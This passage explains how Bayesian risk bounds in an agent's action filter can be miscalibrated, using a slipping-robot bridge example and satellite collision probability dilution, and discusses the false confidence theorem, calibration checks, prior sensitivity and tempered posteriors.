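Suppose the robot slips on 1% of its steps on a bridge when the bridge is dry and 20% when it is wet, but the robot's belief has a single slip rate for all weather. The robot takes 1,000 steps on dry days and slips ten times. Starting from Beta(1, 4), its belief is now Beta(11, 994), with a 95% bound of 1.7%. After 10,000 dry steps and 100 slips, the bound is down to 1.2%. On the first wet day, the true rate is almost 17 times that bound. The extra dry-day data tightened the bound but didn't make it more accurate for wet days.

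Experience of both wet and dry days doesn't fully solve the problem. If each day has an even chance of being wet, the estimate settles at 10.5%, which is wrong every day. Jewson describes the general result that a misspecified posterior concentrates on the hypothesis closest to the true distribution in Kullback–Leibler divergence. Here that hypothesis is the average slip rate.

The bound is also overconfident about the average slip rate. Suppose the robot takes 100 steps a day for 20 days. It treats these as 2,000 independent observations, so its belief has a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. But all the steps on one day share the same weather, so the estimate actually varies by about 2.2 points between sets of 20 days. A nominal 90% bound on the average is therefore too low about 35% of the time, and collecting data on more days doesn't reduce this figure.

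*Variational bagging* (2025) describes the same problem in general terms. When the model is misspecified, the spread of the posterior differs from the spread of the estimate over repeated datasets, so the posterior's credible sets can't be expected to have valid coverage. *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) notes that such sets may be overconfident or too conservative, depending on the true distribution.

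The designer can repair the bridge model by adding the weather to the state. The counts for wet squares then stay at their prior values until the robot walks on them. With a Beta(1, 4) prior, the 90% bound for a wet square is 44%, so a strict filter would keep the robot off the bridge in the rain. This works only if the designer thought of rain and the robot can detect it. The bound from plausible theories has the same limitation, since it requires the prior to give the true theory some weight.

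### Environments that change or hide part of their state

A model can also be right at first and become wrong. Suppose the slip rate is 1% for 2,000 steps, then rises to 5% because the surface has worn down. After another 500 steps, with 25 slips, the robot's mean estimate is only 1.8% and its 95% upper bound is 2.3%. The old data outweigh the new because the model uses a single slip rate for all steps.

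One remedy is for the agent to forget old data gradually, by shrinking its observed counts by 1% before adding each new observation and leaving the prior counts alone. A hundred steps after a change, the new data make up about 63% of the observed counts. But the observed counts can never total more than 100. Even if the robot never slips again, its 90% bound can't fall below about 2.2%, so a filter with a 1% threshold would block the action forever.

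Hidden variables cause a different error. Suppose the robot crosses the bridge in all weather but can't tell whether it is wet. If half the days are wet, a slip raises the probability that the day is wet from 50% to 95%, and the risk of slipping on the next step from 10.5% to 19%. Under a belief based on counts, the risk stays near 10.5%, because only the current state and action are assumed to affect it. If a fall takes two slips in a row, the risk calculated from the counts is 1.1%, while the true average is 2.0%. An agent can keep a second belief about the weather and update it after each slip, but this makes planning harder and again covers only the hidden variables the designer included.

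### How vaguer data can lower the computed risk

In the previous cases, the model of the environment or the data was wrong. *Satellite conjunction analysis and the false confidence theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) studies a problem that can arise even when the model of the measurement errors is correct.

Suppose an action is predicted to land 3 units from the centre of a hazard that extends 1 unit to either side. The prediction error is normally distributed and the prior is flat, so the belief about the landing point is a normal distribution centred on the prediction. The computed risk is the share of this distribution that lies inside the hazard.

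| Standard deviation of the error | Computed risk |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.003% |
| 1 | 2.3% |
| 3 | 16% |
| 10 | 7.6% |
| 100 | 0.8% |

With an error of 100 units, the prediction is almost useless, yet the action passes a 1% risk limit because the belief is spread so widely that very little of it lies inside the hazard. Satellite analysts call this probability dilution.

Carpenter and colleagues showed how dilution affects a decision rule by simulating 10,000 predictions for two objects on course for a direct hit. The objects had a combined radius of 10 m, and the prediction error had a standard deviation of 100 m in each direction. In 2% of cases, the computed collision probability was below 1 in 10,000, a common threshold for ignoring an encounter. By the same calculation, the rule would miss 98% of direct hits if the standard deviation were 700 m, and all of them if it were above about 710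 m. Using this threshold therefore does not limit the chance of missing a collision to 1 in 10,000.

Random errors also tend to make the measured distance too large. In two dimensions, the average squared measured distance equals the true squared distance plus the variances of the errors in the two coordinates. Elkantassi and Davison (2021) warn in *Space Oddity?* that the usual estimate of the collision probability can be badly biased, and they recommend drawing conclusions about the miss distance instead.

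### The false confidence theorem

Balch and colleagues prove that dilution is a special case of what they call false confidence. *An exposition of the false confidence theorem* (Carmichael and Williams, 2018) explains the result. For any true value of the unknown quantity, any posterior with a bounded density, and any two probabilities below 1, such as 99% and 95%, some false statement has a posterior probability of at least 99% in at least 95% of possible datasets.

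The proof uses an interval around the true value so small that the posterior gives it very little probability. The posterior therefore gives nearly all its probability to the false statement that the value lies outside the interval. Nobody would base a decision on most statements of this kind, and Martin (2024) acknowledges in *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?* that the original theorem proves only that they exist.

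Carmichael and Williams found the most extreme effects when the quantity of interest combines several unknowns in a nonlinear way. In one example, the true ratio of two averages was 10, and each simulated dataset had 100 observations of each quantity. In more than 80% of the datasets, the posterior assigned at most 5% probability to the range from 6 to 14.

The risk of an action over several steps is also a nonlinear combination of unknowns. Suppose a robot falls only if five independent safeguards all fail, and it knows nothing about how reliable they are. If it treats each safeguard's failure probability as equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, its 90% bound on the risk of a fall is 8.8% before it has collected any data. A filter with a 10% threshold would allow the action, even if each safeguard actually fails 90% of the time and the true risk is 59%.

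Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, propose replacing the posterior with a confidence distribution, which looks similar but whose intervals must have correct coverage over repeated data. They tested both on two satellites that would only just collide, with a true distance of 1.99 and a combined radius of 2. As the measurement error grew, the posterior probability of a miss kept rising. The confidence distribution gave more than 95% confidence in a miss for only about 5% of the datasets. For a measured distance of 5 and an error of 2.5, it gave 22% confidence in a collision, compared with about 5% for the posterior.

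Martin, Balch and Ferson (2021) reply in *Response to the comment Confidence in confidence distributions!* that confidence distributions have false confidence too, for example about the statement that the distance is either below 1.5 or above 2.5. These distributions are reliable only for statements that a quantity lies above or below some value. An upper bound on risk is such a statement, so this objection seems less serious for an action filter. The harder problem is that one can't combine confidence distributions for separate unknowns by the usual rules of probability, so each new quantity, such as the risk of another action, needs its own derivation.

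### In defence of the low number

Defenders of Bayesian risk estimates reply that a low estimate may be right when little is known. Commenters on the LessWrong post *the false confidence theorem and bayesian reasoning* note that someone who knows nothing about tomorrow's lottery numbers can still be confident of not winning. Most pairs of satellites don't collide, so the estimated risk should be low until there is evidence that a particular pair will. The commenters also deny that adding bad data lowers a Bayesian agent's risk estimate. If an agent with a fairly precise prediction gets a very vague one, its estimate hardly changes. The rows of the table describe agents with different data, not one agent whose data get worse.

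This defence depends on the prior. *A possibility-theoretic solution to Basu's Bayesian–frequentist via media* (2023), which criticises ordinary posteriors, accepts that there is no false confidence if the prior probabilities are real and part of the model. Suppose one in five of the actions that an agent proposes would land in the hazard. With that rate as the prior, a prediction with an error of 100 units leaves the risk near 20%, and the filter blocks the action. With a flat prior, the computed risk never exceeds 0.8%, so the filter allows every action. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but the flat prior badly misrepresents how often the agent is in danger.

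In *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for "Dilution Region" Events*, Hejduk, Snow and Newman agree that a low collision probability due to poor data doesn't show that a satellite is safe, but for practical reasons they recommend treating it like any other low probability. Moving a satellite has its own risks, and operators already accept much of the danger because about 95% of the debris that could destroy a satellite is too small to track.

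They also counted how many extra manoeuvres the alternatives would require, using about 11,000 close approaches to 12 NASA satellites and concentrating on those with large uncertainty. Two days before the closest approach, the ordinary collision probability required action in 48 cases. One alternative recalculates the probability for smaller and smaller uncertainties and uses the highest result, which would be 16% for the vaguest prediction in the table above. It required action in 95 cases. A rule that the 95% uncertainty region must stay clear of the satellite required action in 364.

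Hejduk and Snow (2024), in *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric*, found an even larger difference with a stricter separation rule. Half a day before closest approach, the ordinary threshold required about one manoeuvre per year for each satellite at 600 to 800 km, compared with about 75 under the separation rule.

These arguments apply only partly to an action filter. A satellite that stays on course is very unlikely to hit anything, and operators know from long experience how rarely collisions happen. A robot near a drop can often stand still instead of taking a risky action, and its designer may have no record of how often an unfamiliar action ends in a fall.

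### Checking the calculation in simulation

A designer can test whether a bound does what the belief implies by simulating environments from the prior:

1. Draw an environment from the prior.
2. Simulate the data that the agent would collect in it.
3. Calculate the bound from those data.
4. Calculate the true risk and check whether it exceeds the bound.

Across 1,000 environments, an exact 90% credible bound should be too low about 100 times, with a standard deviation of about 9. A Cantelli bound should usually fail much less often. If a bound fails 150 times, the calculation contains an error, such as a poor approximation of the variance. *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (2018) introduces a fuller version of this test, which checks all confidence levels at once and also works for approximate posteriors, including those from neural networks.

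*Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (2022) describes a method that measures calibration errors but doesn't correct them. *Approximate posterior recalibration* (2026) also adjusts the posterior intervals so that they are roughly calibrated.

*EFTofLSS meets simulation-based inference* (2023) warns, in an application to cosmology, that passing the test doesn't prove that the posterior is correct. A robot that ignored its data and always reported 44%, the 90% quantile of its prior Beta(1, 4), would be wrong exactly 10% of the time and pass. The designer can make the test more demanding by counting only the actions that the filter allowed. An exact credible bound should still fail at most about 10% of the time among those actions, whereas the robot that ignores its data would have no reason to allow one action over another.

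The simulation can't detect a wrong prior or a missing hypothesis, because it generates its environments from the same assumptions as the bound. The belief learned on the dry bridge would pass easily, since no simulated day would be wet.

### Changing the prior and testing predictions

To see how much a bound depends on the prior, the designer can recalculate it with others. Suppose the robot has taken 200 steps without a slip:

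| Prior | 90% bound after 200 clean steps |
|---|---|
| Beta(1, 99) | 0.8% |
| Beta(1, 4) | 1.1% |
| Beta(2, 3) | 1.9% |

With a 1% threshold, the robot could take the action only under the first prior. If the decision changes between reasonable priors, the data aren't yet strong enough to settle it. The designer can also vary the model, for example by assuming that 5% of future days will be wet. On the bridge where the robot slips 1% of the time when it's dry, this nearly doubles the average risk, to 1.95%, however many dry steps the robot has taken. Jewson notes that such tests usually rely on whichever alternatives come to mind, and that formal tests of the model are rare.

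Checking predictions against new data can reveal a problem nobody thought of. If the robot believes that it slips on 1% of its steps, it predicts only a 0.4% chance of two or more slips in the next ten. On a wet day the actual chance is 62%, so an alarm triggered by two slips would often go off within ten steps. But the robot has to walk on the wet bridge to trigger the alarm, and it may fall first. Testing on more dry days wouldn't reveal the problem, because the robot's predictions for those days are accurate.

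### Giving each observation less weight

If the designer suspects that the model is wrong but can't say how, one option is to learn more slowly. A tempered posterior raises the probability of the data to a power w, usually between 0 and 1:

tempered posterior ∝ prior × (probability of the data)ʷ.

Each observation then adds w, instead of 1, to a Dirichlet count. If w is 0.1, a thousand observations count as a hundred, so the belief stays wider.

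Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, showed why this may be necessary even with plenty of data. They fitted a standard regression model, which assumes equally noisy observations, to simulated data in which the noise varied. As the sample grew, the ordinary posterior favoured increasingly complex models instead of settling on a good simple one. Their Safe Bayesian method learns w from the data. It tended to choose small values in such cases, and the results were encouraging.

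Later methods set w differently, for example so that intervals have the right coverage over repeated datasets. Jewson points out that a single w can't generally correct the uncertainty about every parameter at once. Other methods replace the probability of the data with a different measure of fit, which can make the estimate less sensitive to outliers.

On the bridge with changing weather, setting w to about 0.1 gives the belief about the average slip rate roughly the right width, but it doesn't raise the estimate from 10.5% to the wet-day rate of 20%. If the robot has seen only dry days, tempering raises the 95% bound after 1,000 steps from 1.7% to 4.5%, which is still far too low for rain. Tempering makes the agent less certain of what it has learned, but it can't account for a hazard missing from both the model and the data.

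### Why rare harms are the hardest to check

Suppose a filter allows 10,000 actions, each with an estimated risk of 0.01%. On average, one of them should cause harm. If the true risk is three times as high, the average is three, but there is still a 20% chance of seeing at most one harmful action. The designer could easily miss the error even after 10,000 actions.

Simulation has the same difficulty with rare environments. If one environment in a thousand is disastrous and the bound fails only there, a test with 1,000 draws has a 37% chance of including none of them. If the test includes one, the single failure still looks harmless, because a 90% bound is allowed to fail in 100 of the 1,000 draws.

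Hejduk and Snow point out that satellite collisions are so rare that nobody can measure how often the warning system misses one. Operators can't measure the rate of false alarms either, because after a manoeuvre they can't observe what would have happened without it. An action filter creates the same problem, because nobody learns what a blocked action would have done.

One recommended method, by Sweetser and colleagues, assumes that an object will hit the satellite and calculates how often the available data would have triggered a warning. If the system would detect 90% of such collisions, and the satellite's lifetime risk from trackable objects is 0.04% without any avoidance, the remaining risk is about 0.004%. A designer could test an action filter the same way, by simulating only environments where an action is dangerous and counting how often the filter allows it. This needs far fewer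 simulations than waiting for dangerous environments to turn up by chance. But it covers only the dangers the designer thought to simulate, and the designer must still estimate how common those dangers are to calculate the overall risk.
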